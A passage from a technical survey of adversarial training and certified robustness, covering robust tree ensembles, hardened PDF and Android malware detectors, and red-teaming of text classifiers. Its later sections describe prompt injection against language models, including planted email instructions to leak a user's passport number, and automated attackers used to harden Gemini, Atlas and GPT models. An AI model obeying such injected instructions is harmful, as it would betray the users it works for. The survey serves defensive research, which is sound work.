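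| Task and budget per feature | Ordinary trees | Adversarial boosting | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7, 81.0 | 0.0, 27.0 | 0.7, 13.1 | 0.7, 6.6 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7, 55.2 | 26.6, 46.8 | 22.1, 40.3 | 27.3, 35.7 |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 0.4, 89.6 | 2.3, 15.1 | 0.5, 6.9 | 0.7, 3.8 |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 1.7, 99.8 | 5.5, 14.1 | 3.1, 13.2 | 3.6, 8.0 |
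| Speed limit 100 and roadworks signs, 8/255 | 0.9, 6.0 | 1.0, 8.4 | 1.5, 9.7 | 2.6, 4.7 |
| Speed limit 30 and 70 signs, 8/255 | 14.2, 31.4 | 16.2, 26.7 | 11.5, 28.8 | 13.8, 20.9 |

Andriushchenko and Hein's method had the lowest error under attack on all eight tasks they tested, including the six shown here. Chen and colleagues' method lost to adversarial boosting on both pairs of road signs, so accounting for the attacker when choosing splits does not guarantee a better result.

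The ensembles trained on attacks had partly learned to resist one attack program. With deeper trees on the speed limit and roadworks signs, that program caused errors on 6.1% of images for adversarial boosting and 10.5% for the direct method, but the exact worst-case error rates were 13.3% and 10.6%. A defender who tested only with the attack program would have wrongly chosen adversarial boosting.

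Adversarial boosting might have done better with a stronger attack, since each search during training took only ten random steps. On the 2s and 6s, the version with the best validation results had only six trees, compared with 88 for the direct method, which also suggests that the training went badly. Andriushchenko and Hein conclude that either there is a better way to train boosted trees on attacks, or the approach doesn't suit classifiers built in stages. An obvious candidate for a better way is to rebuild the classifier completely in every round, as RAD does.

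None of these comparisons includes training times for adversarial boosting. Doubling the number of training files can quadruple the work in Andriushchenko and Hein's method, but only slightly more than doubles it in GROOT, as in ordinary tree learning. Adversarial boosting needs a new attack on every file for every tree.

More recent work doesn't settle which approach takes less computation. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared several robust tree methods on data that included malware and fraud records. Random forests built with GROOT or with Chen and colleagues' method gave the best accuracy, with and without attacks, for the training time spent. However, methods that did well and trained quickly usually produced ensembles that took a long time to verify. Gerlach and colleagues left out training on generated attacks, which they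 considered redundant because robust splitting already allows for such examples. That is reasonable when the attacker can change each feature by a fixed amount, but not when the attacks come from a program like EvadeML that edits real files.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) retrains tree ensembles on attacks only once. The attacks came from Square Attack, a random search that needs only the classifier's scores, and they enlarged the training data by a quarter. On phishing data, this made boosted trees about as resistant to Square Attack as an ordinary random forest, and lowered accuracy without attacks by only 0.001. However, the comparison doesn't include a robust tree learner.

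### Minibatch adversarial training

In neural networks, the standard form of training on attacks follows a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who wrote it as a min-max problem. The method repeats these steps:

1. Take a small random batch of training examples, called a minibatch.
2. Attack each example with several gradient steps against the current network, staying within the budget.
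3. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the attacked examples.
4. Discard the attacks and take the next batch.

Discarding the attacks makes sense because the aim is to reduce the current worst-case loss. If an attack is the single most damaging one, the slope of the loss at that attack is also the slope of the worst-case loss, so a small enough update in step 3 reduces the worst-case loss. RAD keeps older attacks in its objective even though they may no longer be the worst.

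RAD also needs more storage than minibatch training. A run that goes through 50,000 images 100 times generates 5 million attacks, and RAD would have to keep every new one. Minibatch training keeps none, and relies on small weight updates to avoid the endless alternation that Balcan and colleagues found in linear classifiers.

Minibatch adversarial training is therefore closer to robust optimisation than to RAD, but it still depends on an attack program, which may miss the strongest attack. Finding the strongest attack on a neural network is NP-hard, so the defender can't expect to rule out such a miss. Madry and colleagues also argued that the method needs larger networks to reach good accuracy.

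### A worked certificate

Certified training replaces the attack with an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. The simplest bound tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. Consider a made-up network with two inputs:

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)-\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)-0.3.$$

A malicious file is at (0.5, 0.3), and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Value without attack | Range under attack |
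|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Score | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The lower end of the score's range is −0.1, so the bound doesn't certify the file, even though no attack succeeds. A score of −0.1 would require *x*<sub>1</sub> to be 0.4 in the first term and 0.6 in the second. The true lowest score is 0.1, which the attacker reaches by lowering *x*<sub>2</sub> to 0.2. The hinge loss is 0.7 without an attack and 0.9 under the worst attack, but certified training would use 1.1.

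After training, a verifier can tighten the bound by dividing the problem into smaller ones. If it splits the range of *x*<sub>1</sub> into four equal parts and computes a lower bound on the score for each, the lowest of the four bounds is 0.05, and the file is certified. Real networks may need an enormous number of splits. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), which studies networks trained with interval bounds like the one above, used a cluster with four Nvidia H100 processors per machine for this kind of verification.

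The bound must be quick enough to compute for every training batch. Training with a loose bound favours networks whose ranges stay narrow, and these networks are often less accurate.

### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Researchers usually report three figures for a network at a given attack budget. Clean accuracy is the accuracy without attacks. Attacked accuracy is the share of test images that the network still gets right after an attack program has tried to fool it. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that no attack within the budget works. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) measures attacked accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Accuracy under the worst attack within the budget lies between the certified and attacked accuracy.

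The following results are from 2018 and 2019, as Andriushchenko and Hein collected them, converted here from error rates to accuracy.

| Task and budget per pixel | Method | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | Network trained with interval bounds | 98.3% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| | Network trained to be easy to verify | 97.3% | 92.1% | 80.7% |
| | Boosted trees | 97.3% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
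| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8/255 | Network trained with interval bounds | 49.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% |
| | Network trained to be easy to verify | 40.5% | 26.8% | 20.3% |
| | Boosted trees | 41.5% | 25.3% | 25.3% |

The trees are surprisingly competitive, given that each test uses a single pixel. Andriushchenko and Hein take this as a sign that certified training at large budgets restricted the networks so much that they did little better than trees. They also note that adversarial training usually gives networks much higher clean accuracy than certified training, and higher accuracy under attack. They found the reverse for trees, and attribute the difference to their bound for trees, which is tight and easy to compute.

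Certified training has improved since then. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the undisputed leaders for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 are Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast the network's score can change as the input changes. If the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance and the budget is 0.1, no allowed change can bring a file that scores above 0.2 down to zero. The ball in kernel space gives kernel SVMs a certificate of the same form.

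*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 78.1% at a radius of 0.141, and a clean accuracy of nearly 88% for the most advanced networks of this type. These figures are far higher than those in the table, but the budget is much smaller. If the radius is a straight-line distance, as is usual for these methods, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 pixel values can alter each by only 0.65 of a brightness step, compared with 8 steps in the table.

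Researchers now also combine the two approaches. Both 2026 papers on distillation train a certifiable network to imitate a teacher network, and in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* the teacher's robustness comes from training on attacks. The gains in that paper are similar to those of the best recent algorithms, but they require noticeably more computation for training or verification.

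### What made these methods possible, and the attacks they omit

Trees suit direct methods because each test involves one feature and each tree has a limited number of leaves to check. The usual budget also helps because it lets an attacker change every feature by a fixed amount, so the attacker can make the worst change to each one at the same time. A neural network consists of simple operations whose ranges are easy to bound, but the errors in these bounds can accumulate from layer to layer. An RBF SVM has neither advantage, because every term in its score depends on all the features.

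A fixed budget per feature doesn't suit binary features. If the budget is below 1, the attacker can't change any of them, and if it is 1, the attacker can change them all. Andriushchenko and Hein restrict their work to continuous features. GROOT partly handles binary features by letting the defender specify which ones the attacker can add, remove or not change at all, but it can't limit the total number of changes. TREANT can, because it gives the attacker an overall budget, but it lists the possible attacks in advance, which takes exponential time. In Gerlach and colleagues' tests, TREANT mostly failed to finish within 48 hours on the larger datasets.

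Realisable attacks are harder to handle because one edit to a PDF file can change several features at once, and GROOT treats features as independent. Kantchelian and colleagues' program can include linear rules relating features to each other, but it finds attacks and doesn't train the classifier. The original PDFRate detector was a random forest, so a defender could now rebuild it with GROOT, but would still have to add the files EvadeML produces to the training data to train on them.

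## Whether a retrained classifier resists attacks it was not trained on

A defender can choose which attack program to retrain on, but attackers may use a different one. RAD's bound covers only the attacks its own oracle returns, so only experiments can show whether the protection extends to others. Researchers usually test this by retraining a detector on one attack and then running another against it.

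### Feature-space training against attacks on real files

Tong and colleagues wanted to know whether defenders can replace slow attacks on real files with fast attacks on feature vectors. Two of their four PDF detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, are structure-based, meaning their features are paths through a file's tree of objects. The other two, both versions of PDFRate, use content and metadata.

They hardened the detectors in two ways. One retraining loop used EvadeML, the program that edits real PDF files. The other used coordinate greedy on the feature vectors, with the objective

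$$Q(x')=f(x')+\lambda\sum_j(x'_j-x_j)^2.$$

With *λ* = 0.005, the main setting, changing 100 binary features adds only 0.5 to this objective, so the modelled attacker can make many changes with little penalty.

They then ran EvadeML against every detector, starting from 100 malicious files kept out of training. The table shows evasion robustness, the share of these files for which EvadeML found no working evasion. The next subsection explains the last column.

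| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature-space attacks | The same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not defined |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

With only 100 test files, the gap between 96% and 98% could easily be chance, but the gap between 62% and 96% is far too large for that. Feature-space retraining clearly helped the two structure-based detectors, yet EvadeML still got past them with about a third of the files. Tong and colleagues gave the modelled attacker more freedom by cutting *λ* from 0.05 to 0.005 for SL2013, but robustness rose only slightly and the detector became noticeably worse on ordinary files.

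Retraining PDFRate-R on the feature-space attack made it more robust than retraining it on EvadeML itself, but lowered its ordinary accuracy. Tong and colleagues measure this accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random benign one. The AUC was above 99.99% after retraining on EvadeML and slightly below 99% after feature-space retraining. The loss was largest at low false positive rates, which matter most for a detector that mainly scans harmless files.

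PDFRate-B needed no retraining. This surprised Tong and colleagues because the classifier differs from PDFRate-R only in recording whether each feature is zero or non-zero. The reason may be that adding content to a file can change many real-valued counts but can't change a binary feature that is already 1.

### Conserved features

Coordinate greedy can delete any feature, including the one recording the script that launches the malicious code. Deleting that script from a real file would make the file harmless, but the retraining loop doesn't check for this and adds the result to the training data as malicious.

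Suppose a malicious file differs from a benign one only in containing a script that runs when the file opens. The feature-space attack removes the script, which gives the retraining loop two identical inputs with opposite labels. Training on them makes the detector rely less on the script, even though a real attacker has to keep it. If the attack must leave the script in place, it changes other features instead, and the detector learns to treat the script as a sign of malware whatever else the file contains. This is probably why holding a few features fixed during the attack improved both robustness and ordinary accuracy.

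Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. They found the conserved features of SL2013 automatically.

1. Take a malicious PDF file and delete the objects on one structural path. Run the file in the sandbox. If it still behaves maliciously, the feature for that path is not conserved. Repeat for every path.
2. For each path that remains, replace its objects with objects from a benign file and run the file again. If the malicious behaviour survives, drop the feature.
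3. Combine the results for all the files. The same feature may be essential in one file and dispensable in another, so drop it if it is dispensable in at least three times as many files as it is essential in. Drop any features that depend on it too.

Under this rule, a feature that is essential in 10 files would stay on the list if it were dispensable in 25 files, but not if it were dispensable in 30.

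Only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features were conserved. Tong and colleagues translated these into seven features for Hidost. For PDFRate-B, they deleted the essential objects of each file and recorded which features changed from 1 to 0. This gave four conserved features. They did not define conserved features for PDFRate-R, because the idea is less clear for real-valued features.

About half of the conserved features involve JavaScript. Others, such as the one for the page tree, are also common in benign files, so ordinary feature selection tends to miss them. When Tong and colleagues trained a linear SVM that kept only eight of SL2013's features, just three were conserved. The SVM had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved features.

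Results with the repaired attack model depend on exactly which features are held fixed. Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the JavaScript features, which an expert might pick by hand. This raised SL2013's robustness to 100%, above the 87% for the full list, but gave Hidost only 53%, below the 70% from feature-space retraining with nothing fixed. An incomplete list can therefore be worse than none, and a defender would have to test the retrained classifier against real files to find out whether it is.

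Conserved features also can't replace the rest of the detector. A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files when its threshold was set to flag 4% of benign ones. Checking only for JavaScript missed 14% at the same false positive rate.

### Five attacks other than EvadeML

The procedure for finding conserved features deletes and replaces objects and uses a sandbox, much as EvadeML does. Success against EvadeML is therefore a friendly test of it. Tong and colleagues also tried five other attacks:

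- Mimicry merges the features of a benign file into a malicious one.
- Mimicry+ does the same but imitates the files that look most benign to the detector, and keeps only results that still work.
- MalGAN uses a neural network to choose features to add.
- Reverse Mimicry starts from a benign file and puts malicious code into it.
- A custom attack writes certain names in an equivalent form that PDFRate's feature extraction doesn't recognise.

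Detectors retrained on EvadeML resisted other attacks poorly. Under MalGAN, their evasion robustness was 0% in most cases, while detectors retrained on feature-space attacks with conserved features fixed stayed at 100%. Mimicry+ removed most of the robustness that PDFRate-R had gained from EvadeML, but the version retrained in feature space remained robust. Under the custom attack, PDFRate-R's robustness was 30% after retraining on EvadeML and 100% after feature-space retraining. Reverse Mimicry also defeated most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML.

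The original PDFRate-B resisted EvadeML perfectly without any retraining, but it was vulnerable to Mimicry+. Its perfect score against one strong attack was little evidence that it would resist a different one.

The difference probably comes from the variety of features that each attack can add during retraining. EvadeML takes the objects it inserts from a fixed set of benign files, so its attacks contain only some of the features an attacker could add, whereas coordinate greedy can add any of them. Because MalGAN only adds features, a feature-space attacker could have made any of its changes, though with a penalty, and a monotone classifier would resist it by design.

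However, the comparison has two weaknesses. The EvadeML loop attacked 40 files per round, while the feature-space loop apparently attacked all 5,586 malicious training files, so some of the advantage may come from the number of attacks rather than their type. Tong and colleagues didn't test the two loops with equal numbers of attacks. The MalGAN results are also less realistic than they appear, because MalGAN produced feature vectors, not working PDF files. Tong and colleagues count the attack as realisable because an attacker could add the corresponding objects. This second weakness doesn't affect the results for Mimicry+, Reverse Mimicry and the custom attack.

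Holding the conserved features fixed during training still helped when an attack got around them. The custom attack reduced a PDFRate-B detector that used only conserved features to 0% robustness, but the retrained detector with all 135 features stayed 98% robust because it had learned to use the other features as well.

A retrained classifier still cannot use information that its features leave out. Reverse Mimicry evaded some structure-based detectors by placing JavaScript on paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't record. For similar reasons, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that designers should address evasion in the mapping from files to features rather than leave it entirely to the classifier. For Reverse Mimicry, that would mean recording scripts wherever they occur in the file.

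### Android detectors

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), Berger, Dvir and colleagues repeated the first half of this experiment on Android malware. They also repeated the argument that only retraining fits every model. They used about 75,000 benign apps and 5,700 malicious ones, and again retrained on attacks from 40 malicious apps and tested on attacks from 100 others.

The experiments used three detectors. Drebin is an SVM whose binary features record whether an app contains components such as permissions and suspicious function calls. Drebin-DNN is a neural network that uses the same features. MaMaDroid uses real-valued features that describe how an app's functions call each other, and the version in the main results is a random forest.

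The real-file attacks on Drebin and Drebin-DNN disguise either parts of the code or the permissions an app requests. Those on MaMaDroid rearrange the code. The two feature-space attacks are coordinate greedy and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen features to their extreme values until the detector misclassifies the app. The table gives the share of attacked apps each detector still caught.

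| Detector and test attack | No retraining | Retrained on the test attack | Retrained on coordinate greedy | Retrained on salt and pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, disguised code items | 65% | 90% | 80% | 69% |
| Drebin, encrypted strings | 80% | 92% | 78% | 85% |
| Drebin, all permissions disguised | 42% | 88% | 53% | 55% |
| Drebin, some permissions disguised | 47% | 84% | 59% | 53% |
| Drebin-DNN, disguised code items | 77% | 80% | 74% | 78% |
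| Drebin-DNN, encrypted strings | 84% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Drebin-DNN, all permissions disguised | 61% | 88% | 50% | 62% |
| Drebin-DNN, some permissions disguised | 59% | 81% | 51% | 63% |
| MaMaDroid, code rearranged at random | 0% | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| MaMaDroid, code rearranged using statistics | 0% | 96% | 0% | 0% |

Feature-space retraining usually recovered much less robustness than retraining on the real attack, and it sometimes made the detector easier to evade. Drebin-DNN's robustness to disguised permissions fell from 61% to 50% after retraining on the coordinate greedy attack. On MaMaDroid, neither modelled attack helped.

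These results show that a generic feature-space attack can be a poor substitute, but Berger and colleagues didn't test the repaired kind, which holds conserved features fixed. Their attack on MaMaDroid was also crude, because it changed feature values in steps of 0.01, whereas rearranging the code moves large amounts from some features to others.

The real-file attacks were unusual too, because none of them adapted to the classifier. The attack that disguises all permissions makes the same change to a given app in every round, so the loop adds nothing new after the first. Retraining here mostly improved detection of a known attack. An attack that keeps searching for new evasions, as EvadeML does, is harder to defend against.

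Berger and colleagues tested each detector on the real-file attacks it hadn't trained on, and found more transfer than Tong and colleagues did. Retraining Drebin on partly disguised permissions raised its robustness to the two code attacks by 29 and 11 percentage points, and to fully disguised permissions by 45 points. Training on code attacks transferred less reliably to permission attacks. Retraining Drebin on encrypted strings gained nothing against partly disguised permissions, and training Drebin-DNN on either code attack lowered its robustness to the two permission attacks by 7 and 5 points.

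Small differences in these figures deserve little weight, because the robustness of Drebin-DNN after retraining on fully disguised permissions is 88% in one set of results but 77% when calculated from another.

### New searches and new edits

An attack can be new to the defender because it searches better for combinations of familiar edits, or because it uses edits the defender never considered. The PDF attacks differ from EvadeML in both ways, so Tong and colleagues' results can't separate the effects of these two differences.

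McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) did separate them in *REPLICANT*. They gave every attack on their Android detectors the same set of edits, each of which copies a code fragment from a benign app into a malicious one. Their own attack program, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error which fragment to add next. APG, an earlier program, optimises the changes to each app separately.

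In the hardening tests, REPLICANT and APG both had full access to the detector. After retraining on REPLICANT, fewer than 17% of attacks by either program succeeded. After retraining on APG, the detector was over five times more vulnerable to REPLICANT. When two searches can make the same edits, training on the stronger one can therefore protect against the weaker one, but a defender who trains on the weaker one may wrongly believe the detector is secure.

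They then let the attacker make edits that were not used in training, and the protection weakened as they added more. This agrees with the results for the EvadeML-trained PDF detectors. A better search would not have shown the defender kinds of edits that the attack program couldn't make.

Routine updates can also weaken the hardening. Malware changes over time, so operators often use active learning, in which experts label a few selected new apps and the detector trains on them. McFadden and colleagues found that this restored a hardened detector's performance on new apps but made it less robust to attacks. They also designed a version of active learning that restored performance while preserving robustness.

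### A negative result for kernel SVMs

The most pessimistic study of retraining is *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining* (2024). Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth tested linear, polynomial and RBF SVMs, including the classifiers for which defenders of retraining say it matters most. They attacked them with projected gradient descent, running many versions of the attack at once with different step sizes, budgets and numbers of steps. Their main dataset was artificial and consisted of two clusters of points, one for each class, with centres 10 apart. They also used records of network intrusions and data on Twitter users.

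The retraining tests used 10,000 training examples instead of 100,000 and repeated the attack and the training 20 times. The RBF and polynomial SVMs became more robust, but their average error without an attack rose from 0.02% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing between two equally large classes. The linear SVM kept its ordinary accuracy and gained only a little robustness. Attacks that had worked on the original classifiers still worked on the retrained ones.

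Meyers and colleagues conclude that retraining is unsuitable for kernel SVMs in security-sensitive uses. This contradicts Tong and colleagues, whose RBF SVMs kept an AUC above 99.9% after retraining on EvadeML. The attack budget probably explains much of the difference.

Meyers and colleagues let the attacker change every feature by one standard deviation, measured over both classes together. If the classes are equally large, a feature's variance is the average variance within the classes plus the square of half the gap between the class averages, so half the gap is never more than one standard deviation. The attacker can therefore move a malicious example with its class's average feature values at least to the midpoint between the two averages, on every feature at once.

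The attacker's task can be even easier. With 100 features and a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the class averages are 1 apart on each feature and the overall standard deviation is 1.12. The attacker can then move a malicious example to the centre of the honest class. Retraining labels that point malicious, so the classifier must either flag honest examples or accept the attack. A direct robust method would face the same choice, so this is evidence about the attacker's budget more than about retraining.

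The labels may have made matters worse. RAD attacks only malicious examples and keeps their labels. Meyers and colleagues labelled every attacked example malicious, but did not say whether they attacked only malicious ones. If they also attacked honest examples, the retraining loop taught the classifier to treat slightly altered honest inputs as malicious.

The paper's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. The accuracy charts go up to only about 75%, which doesn't fit an error of 0.02%. Computing time grows exponentially according to the abstract, but linearly according to the results section.

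An attack's running time had a correlation of only 0.18 with the error it caused, compared with 0.54 for its step size. A long run with badly chosen settings can therefore be a weaker test of a retrained classifier than several short runs with different settings.

### When a cheap attack can replace a costly one

Real-file attacks take much longer than feature-space attacks, so defenders have good reason to look for a substitute. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in three applications and tested whether the faster attacks worked as training data. The times below are averages for one attack.

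| Application | Cheap attack | Realistic attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 0.15 seconds | 0.57 or 0.7 seconds | 3.8 or 4.7 |
| Botnet detection from network traffic | 0.12 seconds | 0.95 seconds | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | 0.002 seconds | 45.3 seconds | 22,650 |

At these speeds, 10,000 malware attacks would take 20 seconds with the fast method and more than five days with the realistic one. Methods that follow rules about which features can change together aren't necessarily much faster than the realistic one. MoEvA2, a feature-space method that follows such rules, took 36 seconds per attack on the malware detector.

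Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened each classifier with equal numbers of low-compute and realistic attacks, then tested it against the realistic ones. Training on the low-compute attacks protected the botnet classifier effectively, helped only partly with text, and did not protect the malware detector. Generating more of them didn't close the gap for text or malware. The botnet result is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the realistic attack there also edits features rather than the traffic itself, though under rules meant to keep the traffic possible.

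To explain the results, they compared where the attacks moved each example. One measure was direction: whether the cheap and realistic attacks changed the features in similar proportions. The other was aggressiveness, the distance an attack moves an example, divided by the distance from that example to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class:

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,x')}{D(x,x_{\text{nearest}})}.$$

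If the nearest benign file is 4 units away, an attack that moves a malicious file by 1 unit has an aggressiveness of 0.25, and one that moves it by 6 units has an aggressiveness of 1.5. In the botnet data, the attacks that took little compute to generate went in the same directions as the realistic ones and were about as aggressive. In the malware data, the low-compute attacks went in different directions and were much less aggressive, so training on them protected regions that the realistic attacks didn't enter.

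These measures only partly fit the PDF results. With a small *λ*, Tong and colleagues' modelled attacker could make very large changes, yet EvadeML still evaded the structure-based detectors. Some of those changes would stop real malware from working. Holding the conserved features fixed ruled these out and recovered most of the lost robustness. For a malware detector with binary features, this is probably a better first step than strengthening the modelled attack.

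Computing direction and aggressiveness requires some realistic attacks for comparison, but far fewer than retraining on them would. Before training on thousands of easily generated attacks, a defender can check whether they resemble a few dozen realistic ones.

Real-file attacks may also be scarce. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that an attack program may find no successful variant of a given malware file, and that the variety of its output depends on how many real files the defender starts with. A shortage of attacks doesn't show that the detector is robust. EvadeML produced no successful attacks on PDFRate-B to train on, but Mimicry+ could still evade the detector.

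For most malware detectors, the evidence supports training mainly on a modelled attack that leaves conserved features alone, and keeping the slow real-file attacks for testing. Running EvadeML on 100 test files takes at most 96,000 sandbox tests, a quarter of the maximum for ten rounds of retraining on 40 files. The test should include at least one attack program that makes different kinds of edit. If it finds a weakness, the defender can add the successful attacks to the training data alongside the modelled ones, since RAD can keep attacks from several oracles. Tong and colleagues didn't test a detector retrained on both EvadeML and feature-space attacks, so it is unknown how much the combination would add.

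## Whether repeated rounds keep up with adapting attackers in text classification

The attacks on PDF and Android detectors mostly came from programs, which can make only the kinds of edit their designers built in. Researchers have also studied repeated rounds of attack and retraining for text classifiers, which anyone who can write can attack.

### Why the worst case is hard to write down

Robust optimisation requires specifying a set of changes that preserve the true label. A limit on the number of changed words defines this set poorly for text. "The knife missed his arm" and "The knife pierced his arm" differ by one word, but only the second describes an injury. "He left the sawmill with nine fingers" also describes an injury, yet it shares almost no words with either. The limit therefore allows changes that alter the label and excludes most rewordings that preserve it.

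RAD also has trouble here because it gives each attack the label of the original example. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that most work on text attacks relies on an automatic source of correct labels or assumes that small changes preserve the label. Their task allowed neither, so they paid people to label every attack.

Success is easier to check for some attacks on language models. In indirect prompt injection, for example, someone plants instructions in an email that a model reads for a user. If the instructions are to send the user's passport number to a stranger, a program can check whether the model tries to do so, much as EvadeML's sandbox checks whether a PDF file is still harmful. But Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, call it intractable to list all the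 instructions that might work, and conclude that Google DeepMind can't claim its Gemini models are truly robust.

### Twenty rounds of human-written examples

Earlier studies had collected attacks from people for one to three rounds. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20. Their classifier read a paragraph and a sentence and decided whether the sentence followed from the paragraph. Online workers wrote new sentences about ten paragraphs under one of three conditions:

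- They saw no classifier.
- They tried to fool a classifier that never changed.
- They tried to fool a classifier that the researchers retrained after every round on all the examples so far.

Each group wrote 550 sentences per round. Workers in the last two groups earned a bonus for every sentence that fooled the classifier, if other workers agreed on the correct label. The final test used about 1,000 sentences that experts wrote without trying to fool any particular classifier.

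For the first four rounds, the sentences written without a classifier produced the most accurate model, so a study that stopped after three rounds would have favoured collecting that kind of data. After 20 rounds, the sentences written against the updated classifier produced the most accurate model. Its accuracy was 84.4%, and it made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on the no-classifier data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for that model. People scored 93.2%.

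Workers also fooled the updated classifier less and less often, while their success against the fixed one stayed roughly constant. So new attacks had become harder to write, although some still worked in round 20. Each example written to fool a classifier cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged these examples better value in the long run.

The gains didn't extend to other texts. On two standard datasets with different paragraphs, the three final models did about as well as the model they started from. The researchers collected roughly 700 training examples for each of the ten paragraphs, so a filter operator would need an enormous number of examples to cover all incoming mail as thoroughly.

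### Three rounds on an injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research measured the attacker's effort directly. In their task, a language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. They treated a single missed injury as a catastrophic failure, to represent systems where one mistake could be disastrous.

The researchers retrained the classifier three times, each time adding a new set of attacks and keeping the earlier ones. Contractors wrote the first set by hand, and a language model paraphrased those attacks to produce the second. For the third set, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed one ordinary example for every attack they added.

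The table shows the average time a contractor needed to find one new attack.

| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining roughly doubled the time attackers needed, but the tool almost cancelled that gain. A contractor with the tool took 26 minutes to beat the hardened classifier, compared with 20 minutes for an unaided contractor to beat the original.

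The final classifier caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier versions. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that the remaining weaknesses existed before retraining.

Ordinary test data would not have shown the improvement. Every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious examples that weren't designed as attacks. All versions also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. That rate is workable for a story generator, which can try again, but not for a spam filter, which would discard a quarter of legitimate mail.

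The time contractors took to find attacks may also overstate the protection. They tended to submit borderline cases against the hardened classifiers, but Ziegler and colleagues, using the same tool, found attacks with explicit injuries.

### Retraining language models in use

Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model as the attacker, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI now use programs to generate training attacks in bulk. Shi and colleagues describe how DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked on earlier versions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company retrained the Atlas agent, which operates a web browser for the user, after an automated attacker found a new class of injections.

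*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper with the same first author as the 20-round study, describes a much larger attacker trained by trial and error against many language models that were learning to resist it. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting and completing the user's task. OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6.

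Anthropic's safeguard classifiers are closer to the detectors discussed so far. They screen users' conversations with a language model for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four successive systems.

| System | How often the developer retrained it | Measure of success | Whether the test attacker adapted |
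|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Results cover one new version | Share of test conversations in which an attack extracts private data | Yes, the programs searched again using the new model |
| Atlas browser agent | "Continuously", with no schedule given | No figures | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 | Every main release since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 | Share of attacks that succeed | Partly, by querying the new model |
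| Anthropic's classifiers | Three new systems after the oldest one tested | Serious flaws per 1,000 queries, and hours to find them | Yes, people attacked each system afresh |

The starting point for GPT is uncertain because the paper gives GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the accompanying announcement, gives GPT-5.3.

### Old attacks and new ones of the same kind

Retraining works well against attacks the defender already has. DeepMind collected 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. OpenAI reports a similar drop in the success rate of a class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

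New attacks of a familiar kind are a harder test. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all coding tasks out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. Training on weak attacks therefore gave some protection against stronger ones, but the same attacker produced all of them.

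### Attackers who respond to the new model

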